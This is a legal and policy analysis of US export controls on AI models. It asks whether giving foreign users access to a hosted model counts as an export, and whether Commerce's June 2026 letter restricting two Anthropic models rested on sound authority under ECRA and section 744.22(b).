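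The threshold can also cover too many models. BIS observed that leading developers were scaling up their training severalfold each year. At that rate, training runs of 10²⁶ operations would soon be ordinary, and the entry would include models that pose no unusual danger. The exclusion for weaker models would prevent this only if open models advanced at a similar pace.

The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows another limit of counting training operations. The two are versions of one underlying model, so the count would barely distinguish them, if at all. That is reasonable for a control on weights, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's separate classifiers. But officials in June were worried about hacking ability and about whether the safeguards on a hosted model would hold, and the number of training operations is not evidence about either.

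Training compute still has practical advantages. Developers set a budget for it before training begins, so a company can tell in advance whether its model will need a license. Tests of dangerous abilities require a working model, and experts may disagree about the results. A count of operations therefore helps officials decide which models to examine, but it is a poor final test of which ones are dangerous. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

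### How the rule ended

The Diffusion Rule had few defenders by the spring of 2025. Chip companies objected to losing sales, and many friendly governments objected to their place in the rule's ranking of countries. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, were not on the list of favored countries. *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* (Hoefer, 2025) was sympathetic to the rule but still called it imperfect. Hoefer wanted the government to adjust the rule and classify models by risk level and intended use.

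On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

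The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months because a press release does not repeal a regulation. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release counted as a rule. It was also unclear how much of the original rule the government would rescind. Its regulatory agenda for spring 2025 mentioned rescinding only "portions" of it, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) noted when BIS sent a successor to the White House for review in February 2026.

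Entry 4E091 was still part of the EAR when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but it was not one of the two legal grounds in his letter. Using it would have meant reviving a rule the administration had publicly disowned. It also would not have restricted the use of a hosted model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim rule, mainly concerns foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, but it also states that the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that 4E091 is among the provisions removed. BIS kept a few parts of the old rule that concern chips,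 including an exception for chip manufacturing.

The Commerce Control List currently has no entry specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights that are subject to the EAR generally fall into the residual class EAR99, unless an entry for another technology covers them. End-use and end-user controls still apply. For example, a developer may not knowingly send weights to a Chinese military-intelligence agency without a license.

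BIS could list weights again without reviving the old threshold. Mayer Brown suggests a category called 0Y521, which BIS uses for items it wants to control before writing a permanent entry. Once officials decided which technical features make a model dangerous, they could publish them there, and every developer could check its models against the same criteria.

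## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The withdrawn list entry for weights would have controlled copies of a model. The June 2026 order also restricted use, because it barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. The military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited lets Commerce require licenses for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It therefore covers ordinary users only if answering their prompts counts as one of those acts.

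The Harvard Law Review essay points out that neither ECRA nor the EAR establishes that giving access to a model is an export. On the most natural reading of the current rules, the provider of a hosted model has not exported it, because users do not receive the model itself. A small share of the model's answers may still be exports themselves.

### The definitions of export and release

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export includes "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" in any manner. It also includes a deemed export, which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The government would therefore have to show that something controlled left the United States if the customer is in Toronto, or that a release occurred if the customer is a Canadian in Seattle on a work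 visa.

Under Section 734.15, an inspection counts as a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code. For example, letting a visitor watch a sealed machine run is not a release, because watching it does not show the visitor how to build one.

BIS adopted this wording in June 2016. The older definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also counted applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States", a category with no equivalent in the current definition. That category came closest to covering expertise delivered as a service, although it concerned people's knowledge rather than software's capabilities.

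Fable 5's weights are subject to the EAR because nearly everything in the United States is, but not every use of them is an export. A machine tool in Ohio is also subject to the EAR. If its owner uses it to cut parts for a German customer, the owner exports the parts but not the tool, and whether the parts need a license depends on what they are.

### One prompt from Canada

Suppose an accountant in Toronto subscribes to a hosted model that runs on a server in Virginia, and asks it to explain a Canadian tax rule.

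| Step | What crosses the border | Has the provider exported something controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant opens the provider's app | A small program that displays the conversation goes to Canada | Probably not. It is an export of software if the program is not freely available, but the program contains no part of the model |
| The provider sets up an account | A password or access key goes to Canada | Probably not, unless the key counts as a "software key" |
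| The accountant sends the prompt | Text enters the United States | No |
| The server runs the model | Nothing | No. BIS has treated computing as a service |
| The server returns the answer | Text goes to Canada | Only if the answer contains controlled technology, which a tax explanation does not |

The weights stay in Virginia. If the provider instead served Canadians from a data center in Montreal, it would have exported the weights when it copied them there, and the accountant's prompts would not count as another export.

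If the accountant moves to Seattle on a temporary visa, nothing crosses a border, so only the deemed-export rule could apply. The accountant still sees only an answer on a screen, not the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. The essay concludes that without a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

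The result could change with the prompt. If the accountant asked for working code to exploit an undiscovered flaw in a company's firewall, and the model supplied it, the code sent to Canada might itself be controlled.

### The advisory opinions on cloud services

BIS has published three advisory opinions about cloud computing, a service similar to hosted models. These opinions are written answers to companies that ask how the regulations apply to them.

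BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. In June 2026 Anthropic had to shut down two models because it could not check its customers' nationality.

A provider could still be exporting if it sent customers software or technical instructions that were not public. A separate rule, Section 744.6, forbade Americans from knowingly helping with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work without a license, even through a service that the EAR did not otherwise cover. A provider that knew a customer was designing a chemical weapon therefore could not rely on the opinion.

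BIS also considered who exports the data that customers produce on rented computers. It decided that the provider is normally not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a customer abroad could not be the exporter either. Data produced by such a customer could apparently leave the country without an exporter.

The January 2011 opinion addressed cloud companies whose foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS reasoned that the company was not an exporter and so could not be making a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they export anything in the ordinary sense. Even if BIS was right, the opinion would not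 help an AI company much with foreign engineers who work on the company's own weights and code, because it concerned customers' technology.

The 2014 opinion addresses the situation closest to a hosted model. A company had asked about an online store whose customers used applications on the store's servers and never downloaded them. BIS found "no export of software" in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), because users sent in data and received processed data back. It applied this reasoning even to restricted encryption software used by foreign governments, although downloads by some of those governments would have required a license. DeButts (2014) wrote that the opinion completed the explanation of how such companies could legally serve customers abroad without export authorization.

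BIS based its answer on where the copy of the software was, even though someone abroad who runs a photo editor on an American server can do almost everything they could do with an installed copy. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a "literalist" view of software exports. By BIS's reasoning, a provider that keeps a model's weights in Virginia does not export them by running them for someone in Toronto.

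But BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context". The National Law Review warned cloud companies that, because of this statement, a service could trigger export rules even if it transmitted no software. BIS's statement also supports the argument that some of a model's answers are exports.

All three opinions are on BIS's public list, *Advisory Opinions*, and Mayer Brown reports that companies across the industry have relied on them. They are strong evidence of how BIS has understood its own rules since 2009, but they do not guarantee that it will always read them this way. BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations, and the facts of hosted AI do differ. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said that providers could not see which applications their customers ran, whereas an AI company chooses the model, trains it, and runs classifiers over the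 requests and answers. BIS also states in Section 734.3(d) that its advisory opinions are not determinations that an item is subject to the EAR.

### Potential access and object code

When BIS rewrote the definition of release in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item may not count as one. It also said that "potential access" does not count, since someone who could reach a technology but has not done so has learned nothing about it. The Harvard Law Review essay relies heavily on this explanation. An employee whose badge opens a room of controlled blueprints has potential access to the blueprints, but has not received them until they look at them or are shown them. A user of a hosted model has even less access, because an ordinary account offers no way to reach the weights.

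The rules on encrypted files and their passwords also depend on whether the technology is released. A password that let a foreign engineer download controlled weights could need a license, but a password for a chat service would not, because the weights stay on the server.

The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, so an American company can give a foreign engineer in Seattle a complete working program without making a deemed export. BIS excludes object code even though someone could reconstruct source code from it, slowly and with difficulty. The essay argues that BIS can therefore hardly treat model access as a release on the ground that someone might reconstruct the model from its answers. The user of a hosted model also receives less than the engineer, who can keep the program and study it.

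This comparison is weaker for models than for ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code but not technology, and BIS classed weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule. The exclusion also applies only inside the United States, since sending object code to Toronto is an ordinary export. For a user in Toronto, the better argument is that the provider has not sent the program at all.

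### Access itself as the export

A ban on all foreign users is easiest to defend if giving someone access to a model counts as transferring the model. An accountant's tax question would then need a license as much as a request for an exploit, because the content of the answer would not matter. Lutnick's letter fits this theory best, because it named the two models and did not specify any kind of answer. Mayer Brown notes that this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The same reasoning could apply to many other cloud-based AI products.

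The theory also leads to an awkward result for Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public. The EAR exclude published technology and software, which the Harvard Law Review essay considers a plausible defense for Anthropic. Commerce could answer that Fable 5 was never published because its users could not copy the model or pass it on, but that is also a good reason to think they never received it. Anthropic could not make the same argument about Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners.

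The government might find more support in a provision on software keys that BIS added in December 2024. Under Section 734.19(b), a key that lets a customer use software has the same classification as that software and requires the same authorization to export. Every customer of a hosted model needs some kind of credential. If the model is software and the credential is a software key, sending the credential to Toronto requires a license whenever sending the model there would. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, includes software license keys among the things that a remote user could not receive under BIS's traditional position on cloud software.

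This argument has two problems. First, the provision seems to be about keys for software the customer already has or is about to get. For example, BIS explains that a license to export the software also covers its key. A password for a remote service does not make any copy of the model usable on the customer's own computer. Second, the provision covers software and hardware but not technology, so the government would have to abandon its earlier classification of weights as technology. If the government overcame both problems, it could require a license for every user abroad, but the ordinary deemed-export rule would still not cover foreigners inside the United States if the model were object code.

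### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, which does not depend on users receiving the model. The EAR cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, and his example is equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. If a model tells a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer may itself be technology under the EAR. The user receives the answer, so a release has clearly occurred, just as an engineer who emailed the user the same instructions would be exporting them.

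This theory is the easiest to reconcile with the cloud opinions, since BIS left open the possibility that a cloud service might export technology. A provider could respond that it is not the exporter of its model's answers, just as the provider in the 2009 opinion was not the exporter of its customers' data. But the customers in that opinion used the provider's machines to process their own data. A hosted model may supply technical information that was not in the prompt, so it is harder to treat the customer as the source of that information.

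To require a license for a particular answer, the government would have to establish several facts:

- The answer contains technology and not just information on a sensitive subject. Mayer Brown notes that ECRA refers to information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, while the EAR use the word "required". Either way, the information has to relate to an identifiable item.
- The information is not already public. An explanation of a published encryption standard would be outside the EAR, while instructions for exploiting an undiscovered flaw might be covered.
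- A license requirement applies to that technology for that user or destination. Controlled technology may need a license for China but not for Canada.

Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would help someone develop, produce or use. It also did not mention individual answers, and the Harvard Law Review essay makes this omission its main reply. The essay adds that the answers do not exist until someone asks for them. A ban on access therefore restricts only potential access to technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

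On its own, the theory supports controls on dangerous answers, or on the functions that produce them, but not cutting off users like the accountant, who receive only harmless answers. To extend it to every foreign user, the government would have to argue that the provider must withhold all answers because it cannot reliably separate dangerous ones from harmless ones. Rozenshtein observes that the case for such a precautionary ban depends on whether the provider's filters work, which Anthropic and the administration disputed in June.

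If the filters fail badly, a broad ban may be sensible policy, but it is still hard to defend as an export control. Tax advice to one customer does not become an export because another customer might receive controlled technology. The EAR normally address such risks based on what the exporter knows. A provider that knew an account was collecting attack code for a military-intelligence service in China could need a license to keep serving that account, and this requirement would not affect other accounts.

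Mayer Brown says BIS may have meant only to address the models' offensive abilities, not to claim authority over AI models in general. The order would then be a precedent mainly for products that can find or exploit software flaws. However, this interpretation is hard to reconcile with a license requirement that applied to all uses by all foreign persons.

### Distillation as a transfer of the model

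Access to a hosted model can also undermine a control on its weights through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on the hosted model's answers. If the new model is nearly as good as the original, the provider has lost much of what the control would have protected. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will argue that this risk makes access equivalent to release, and notes that Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting abilities this way.

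Distillation is a reason a government might want to restrict access, but it does not fit the definition of release well. Most users never distill anything, so for them the risk is again only potential. Even successful distillation produces different weights that behave similarly, without revealing the original ones. The essay's comparison with object code also applies here, since BIS does not treat the possibility of reverse engineering as a release of source code.

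A more careful argument would focus on the model's answers, which do cross the border. Millions of answers together are information that helps someone develop another AI model, so the government could treat the whole collection as "technology" even if each answer is harmless. But the control list no longer has an entry specifically for AI models, so a license requirement would probably have to be based on the user or the intended use. The clearest case would be a laboratory working for a foreign military-intelligence service.

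Either version supports restrictions on people who could plausibly be distilling a model. The government might require licenses for bulk access by rival developers, or for resellers that conceal their customers. It would have little reason to stop someone who sends a few prompts a day. Nationality is also a poor test, because a foreign laboratory can collect answers through accounts held by Americans.

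### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority by amending ECRA to let it regulate foreign persons' remote access to items under US export jurisdiction. BIS could then regulate the Toronto accountant's use of the model directly, without having to show that anything controlled had left Virginia.

The bill would not itself require a license for any model, since BIS would first have to use the new power. Mayer Brown describes the bill as applying to items subject to the EAR, which would include unpublished weights even though they are not on the control list. But Rozenshtein describes it as applying to "controlled" technology. If "controlled" means only listed items, BIS would have to list a model or its weights before it could restrict remote access to them.

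The bill was still pending on June 30, 2026, according to Mayer Brown. If both chambers have not passed it by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as evidence that current law does not cover remote access. If BIS already had this power, the House would have had less reason to pass the bill. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. Courts also tend to be cautious about using a later, unenacted bill to interpret an older statute, and only one chamber had passed this one.

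The bill also concerns what ECRA allows, whereas the advisory opinions concern what the EAR currently cover, and the two may differ. In Section 734.1(c), BIS explains that its definitions show how far it has exercised its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. BIS might therefore be able to broaden its definition of export without new legislation. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Congress appears to have accepted the agency's decision to treat deemed exports as exports. But when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, BIS had not adopted a broader definition for hosted software, and its published guidance still suggested that providing access to such software was not an export.

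### How the November 2026 rule controls remote computing

In November 2026 BIS restricted one kind of remote access without redefining "export". Its interim final rule deals with Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips but can rent time on them in another country. Under the 2009 opinion, renting out computing power was not an export, so a data center in Japan could lawfully install the chips and sell a customer in China access to them.

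The new Section 744.24 requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the data center will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online stores use to suggest products.

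Morrison Foerster explains how the main conditions work:

- The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS uses for chips' computing power. BIS adds up the power available to the covered customers at one data center, or across several that operate as a single system.
- The requirement can apply after delivery. If the data center in Japan first serves only Japanese companies and later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold, whoever holds the chips needs a license for the change of use.
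- Data centers that were already providing such services must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026, or "face future export restrictions."

The legal mechanism differs from the one in the June order. BIS treats the shipment of the chip, or a later transfer of it, as the export. It treats the Chinese customer's remote access to the data center as the end use that triggers the license requirement, not as an export itself. American chips remain subject to the EAR after they leave the country, so BIS can attach conditions to them abroad without the Remote Access Security Act. Wiley concludes that the rule substantially narrows the old exemption for cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

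The provisions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) summary concern chips, data centers, chip manufacturing and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. None requires a license for prompting a hosted model. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said the purpose was to control remote access to advanced "chips and servers." The agency discusses models as a reason for controlling the computing power that foreign companies use to train and run them.

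The rule might still affect some hosted models indirectly. If an American AI company runs its model on exported chips in Japan and sells a very large volume of answers to a Chinese corporation, BIS might argue that the corporation has crossed the threshold, because the license requirement covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power and producing answers takes computing power. The test would still be how much computing power the customer received, regardless of the model's capability, so heavy use of a weak model could exceed the threshold while a few prompts to the most dangerous model would not. The rule also applies only to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not affect a model that runs on chips in Virginia that have never left the country.

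## How Commerce can impose a license requirement on one company by letter

BIS sets most license requirements in published regulations that bind every exporter. Lutnick's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an is-informed letter, a private notice that bound only Anthropic. Chip companies had received such letters for years, but this one, sent in June, covered far more people than theirs did. Neither of its two legal grounds probably supports its full scope.

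### How an is-informed letter works

The letters usually rest on Part 744 of the EAR, where BIS sets out the end uses and end users for which exporters need a license. A typical section applies to exporters who know that an item is headed for a dangerous use, but a further clause lets BIS require a license from an exporter who does not know this. Section 744.22 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*) and section 744.9, on certain cameras (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), both have such a clause.

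Under section 744.22, the process runs as follows:

1. BIS finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in a military-intelligence use or with a military-intelligence user. It does not have to show that anyone has already diverted the item, or hear the company first.
2. BIS tells the company which exports now need a license. The requirement is as binding as any other in the EAR, and BIS treats violations the same way, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025).
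3. The company stops those exports or applies for licenses. Officials begin with a presumption of denial, and the only license exception is for certain government shipments.
4. BIS changes or ends the requirement by sending another letter. Until then it stays in force, unless the first letter set an end date.

Federal agencies normally have to propose a rule and consider public comments before it can bind anyone, but ECRA exempts export controls from that procedure and from ordinary judicial review. Rozenshtein describes the letter as a way to avoid the delay of notice and comment. Since BIS does not publish its letters, outsiders usually learn of them from recipients or leaks.

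CM Trade Law's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) summarizes the milder notices that BIS also sends. One of these, the "supplier list" letter, names a foreign party whose past dealings worry BIS, and the recipient is supposed to review its own transactions for any connection. The recipient of an is-informed letter has no such discretion, because BIS has already decided that the exports need a license.

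### The letters to chip companies

On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. RTTNews' *U.S. Imposes New License Requirement For Future Export Of Some Chips* (2022), citing Nvidia's regulatory filing, reported that the stated reason was the risk of military use in the two countries. Nvidia's competitor AMD announced that its own chips faced similar restrictions.

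Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule codified the earlier letters, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). BIS now published technical thresholds that any company could check, instead of naming products. A chip needed a license if it exceeded 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second.

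Until the new chip controls took effect, companies selling similar products faced different rules. Before a public briefing on the rule, one questioner pointed out that computer manufacturers that built the same Nvidia and AMD chips into their own machines had received no letters. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Kendler (2022), the BIS official in charge of export administration, confirmed that these manufacturers could ship the machines to China without a license until October 21, which gave them eight more weeks than Nvidia. Kendler would not comment on whether the letters existed, although Nvidia and AMD had both announced them.

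The trade lawyer Nancy Fischer complained about this unequal treatment in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). She said BIS was sending more letters "to try to get ahead of" its own regulation of emerging technologies. A company that received one could lose its Chinese customers to a competitor that had not.

In April 2025 the government used the same method against Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that the company was selling in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of chips that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). The government licensed some H20 sales in August, but by early 2026 Nvidia had earned only about $60 million from them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published licensing conditions for certain advanced chips (BIS,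 2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. BIS and other agencies then decide license applications case by case.

Other letters never became rules. In May 2025 BIS wrote to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which make chip-design software. Cadence's letter required a license whenever any party to a transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Kirkland & Ellis called this a new use of such letters, because BIS had traditionally named particular buyers and was now treating a whole country as a diversion risk. Chinese customers could keep running software they had already installed, but the companies could not send them updates or patches.

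BIS withdrew these restrictions in early July. Synopsys (2025) announced that a second letter had rescinded the first, effective immediately, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) reported the same for Cadence. Neither company mentioned a finding that the military risk had fallen. Kirkland & Ellis had linked the letters to trade negotiations over rare earth minerals and said the government might retract them if relations with China improved. The quick reversal suggests that trade bargaining mattered as well as the military risk BIS had cited.

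### Whether section 4817 allows a letter before agencies identify the technology

The first legal ground in Lutnick's June 2026 letter was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which expressly allows controls by letter. Under the text on govinfo, the Secretary of Commerce may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", but only for "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)".

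Subsection (a) requires the President to set up a regular process for identifying emerging and foundational technologies. The process must include the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The agencies consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well those controls would limit its spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

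On the most natural reading, agencies must first identify a technology as essential to national security, and Commerce may then send letters while BIS writes a permanent regulation. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), which the law firm Akin Gump published soon after Congress passed the law, reached a similar conclusion, that Congress had effectively required an "interagency, regular order process". On this reading, Commerce could use section 4817 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if agencies had already identified a technology that included them. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. In the letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process.

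Commerce has two plausible replies. The first is that the comment period can come after the control. Congress did not specify that the public must comment on each technology separately, or that the comment period must end before the first control. If the comment period had to end first, an interim control would be nearly useless against a sudden danger, because BIS could almost have finished a regulation by then. This argument about timing is reasonable, but Commerce would still need an interagency identification of some kind.

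The other reply is that agencies had already identified a category of AI broad enough to include the two models, so Commerce would not need to repeat the process for every new product. But the broader the category, the less the agencies could have learned about the questions Congress told them to consider. For instance, whether foreign developers have something comparable is a different question for AI in general than for a model that can chain unknown software flaws into attacks.

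Other parts of section 4817 also fit the June letter poorly, though they don't clearly forbid it:

- When Commerce sets the level of control, it has to take into account which countries already face restrictions, and who might use the technology and for what. Lutnick set the same requirement for Iceland as for Iran. However, the statute sets only a minimum, a license for countries under a US embargo, and Commerce may go further.
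- Commerce does not have to require a license for the sale of a finished product that a company generally offers to its customers. Fable 5 was arguably such a product. Commerce may still control one, but the exception suggests that Congress was mainly worried about companies handing over the underlying technology.
- The State Department has to propose each identified technology to the relevant international export-control groups. That makes sense for a type of technology, but it is hard to see what the department would propose about two products of one company.

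### Whether section 744.22(b) can support a worldwide requirement

Section 744.22(b) applies to "any item subject to the EAR", which includes unlisted items such as model weights, and it has no identification step. Its limits concern who might end up with the item.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued controls on military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), citing ECRA's instruction to control Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services. The current section covers the services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few countries under stricter restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence user, such as Russia's GRU, is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed forces or national guard. Civilian spy agencies don't meet this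 definition, and BIS refers exporters to a different section for them.

A military-intelligence *use* is also defined narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of such an organization. Searching a foreign bank's software for flaws would not obviously qualify. This doesn't defeat Lutnick's order, because BIS may also act on the risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, whatever that user does with it.

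The best argument for a worldwide requirement is that the list of countries limits final users rather than first recipients. Smugglers send goods through third countries, and the section covers the listed services "wherever located". A GRU officer could open an account with a hosted model under a Canadian name. If Anthropic and BIS cannot tell which accounts belong to such people, every foreign account carries some risk of diversion.

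This argument is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to organizations it chose. BIS could have examined those organizations individually, and Commerce exempted a list of them two weeks later. If officials suspected one telecommunications company, they could have required a license for that company alone, which is how BIS traditionally used these letters.

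Even for Fable 5, the argument would make the list of countries mostly pointless. Foreign spies can open accounts with almost any popular online service, so almost all of them would carry the same risk. The only remaining limit would be that the risk must be "unacceptable", and Lutnick gave no facts to explain why this one was.

In addition, BIS may require licenses only for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)". A letter that names a chip and three Chinese buyers clearly meets that condition. Lutnick named two models but included every foreign person. The text does not make clear whether naming the item alone is enough.

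The licensing procedure suggests that BIS wrote the section with suspicious recipients in mind. An applicant must provide all known information about the military-intelligence use or user, and officials then review the application with a presumption of denial. If Anthropic had applied for a license to serve a children's hospital in Ottawa, it would have had no military-intelligence user to describe but would still have had to overcome that presumption.

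Lutnick cited both provisions. Section 4817 requires identification but is not limited to certain countries' intelligence services, while section 744.22(b) requires a risk involving those services but no identification. To uphold the whole order, a court would have to find one of the two sufficient by itself. If the court rejected the use of section 4817, Commerce's case would be strongest for restricting users with a plausible connection to the listed services and weakest for restricting everyone else.

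### Kessler's testimony on interagency review

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 for more enforcement staff and did not mention the letter to Anthropic. When committee members raised the letter, he defended issuing it without interagency review. According to S&P Global, he said that for is-informed letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for licenses. BIS does not need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to issue these letters.

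He appears to be right about section 744.22(b), since the clause lets BIS inform an exporter and mentions no other department. Oddly, the three departments may review an application to give one foreign hospital access to Mythos 5, but BIS can restrict access worldwide without asking any of them.

Kessler's answer is incomplete for section 4817. He compared letters with license applications, but agencies use the interagency process in subsection (a) to decide whether a technology belongs under the section at all. His testimony would be consistent with the statute if agencies had completed that process before June. If they had not, the lack of review is evidence that Commerce could not rely on section 4817. Under the statute, Commerce also sets the level of control "in coordination with" other departments, although the words "as appropriate" leave Commerce some discretion over which ones.

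Members of both parties questioned the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security," but that he expected the government to write more rules on frontier model releases.

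Kessler also described the letter's effect on other developers. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward voluntarily before a release. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A letter to one company can therefore influence others, although they have no published standard for what would trigger one.

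### The more public instruments

Commerce could have imposed the license requirement publicly under section 744.22(b), which lets BIS notify exporters individually, by amending the EAR, or through a separate notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. A public notice could have announced the requirement and its legal basis without describing the jailbreak. Officials may have had good reasons to keep the technical details secret, but those reasons do not explain why the whole order had to be secret.

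BIS can also use 0Y521, the temporary category that Mayer Brown suggested for AI models. The Y stands for a letter from A to E that shows the type of item, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. As the Federal Register (2020) explains, Commerce needs the agreement of the Departments of Defense and State, and must determine that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. The classification lasts for one year. According to Export Compliance Daily (2022), BIS may extend it twice, by a year each time, and may extend it further only if its Under Secretary finds that this serves national security or foreign policy.

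BIS has already used the category for AI software. In January 2020 it listed software designed to automate the analysis of satellite and other geospatial imagery, including by training a neural network. The United States then proposed an international control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but members did not meet that year because of the pandemic, according to a notice on govinfo. BIS extended the classification for a year and later for another. It published its reasons for the second extension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), as its rules require for every extension.

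A frontier model could go into the same category, but BIS would first have to describe the controlled item in terms other developers could apply. Naming Fable 5 would not help a company decide whether its own model was covered. BIS could define the item by its hacking abilities, but that would require agreement on a test. Two departments would also have to approve, and there was little time for that on June 12.

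An interim final rule can be more elaborate and permanent than a letter. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its chip rule into force in stages, beginning on the day it filed the document, and accepted comments for 60 days after publication. The rule included exceptions, such as a six-month general license to prevent supply chain disruptions. BIS received more than 100 written questions before its briefing and answered some publicly. Interim final rules can still surprise companies. In September 2025 BIS gave one day's notice of its affiliates rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they own. BIS has since suspended that rule, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026).

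When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposes a rule, it asks for comments before anyone has to comply. Its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed new restrictions on Americans' support for foreign military and intelligence users. Exporters could point out problems in advance, but the proposal itself restricted nothing.

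| Instrument | Speed | Publicity | Who must comply | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Immediate | Private, unless someone discloses it | The company that receives it | Until BIS sends another letter |
| 0Y521 classification | Can be immediate on publication, after Defense and State agree | Public | Every exporter of the item | One year, with two one-year extensions and possibly more |
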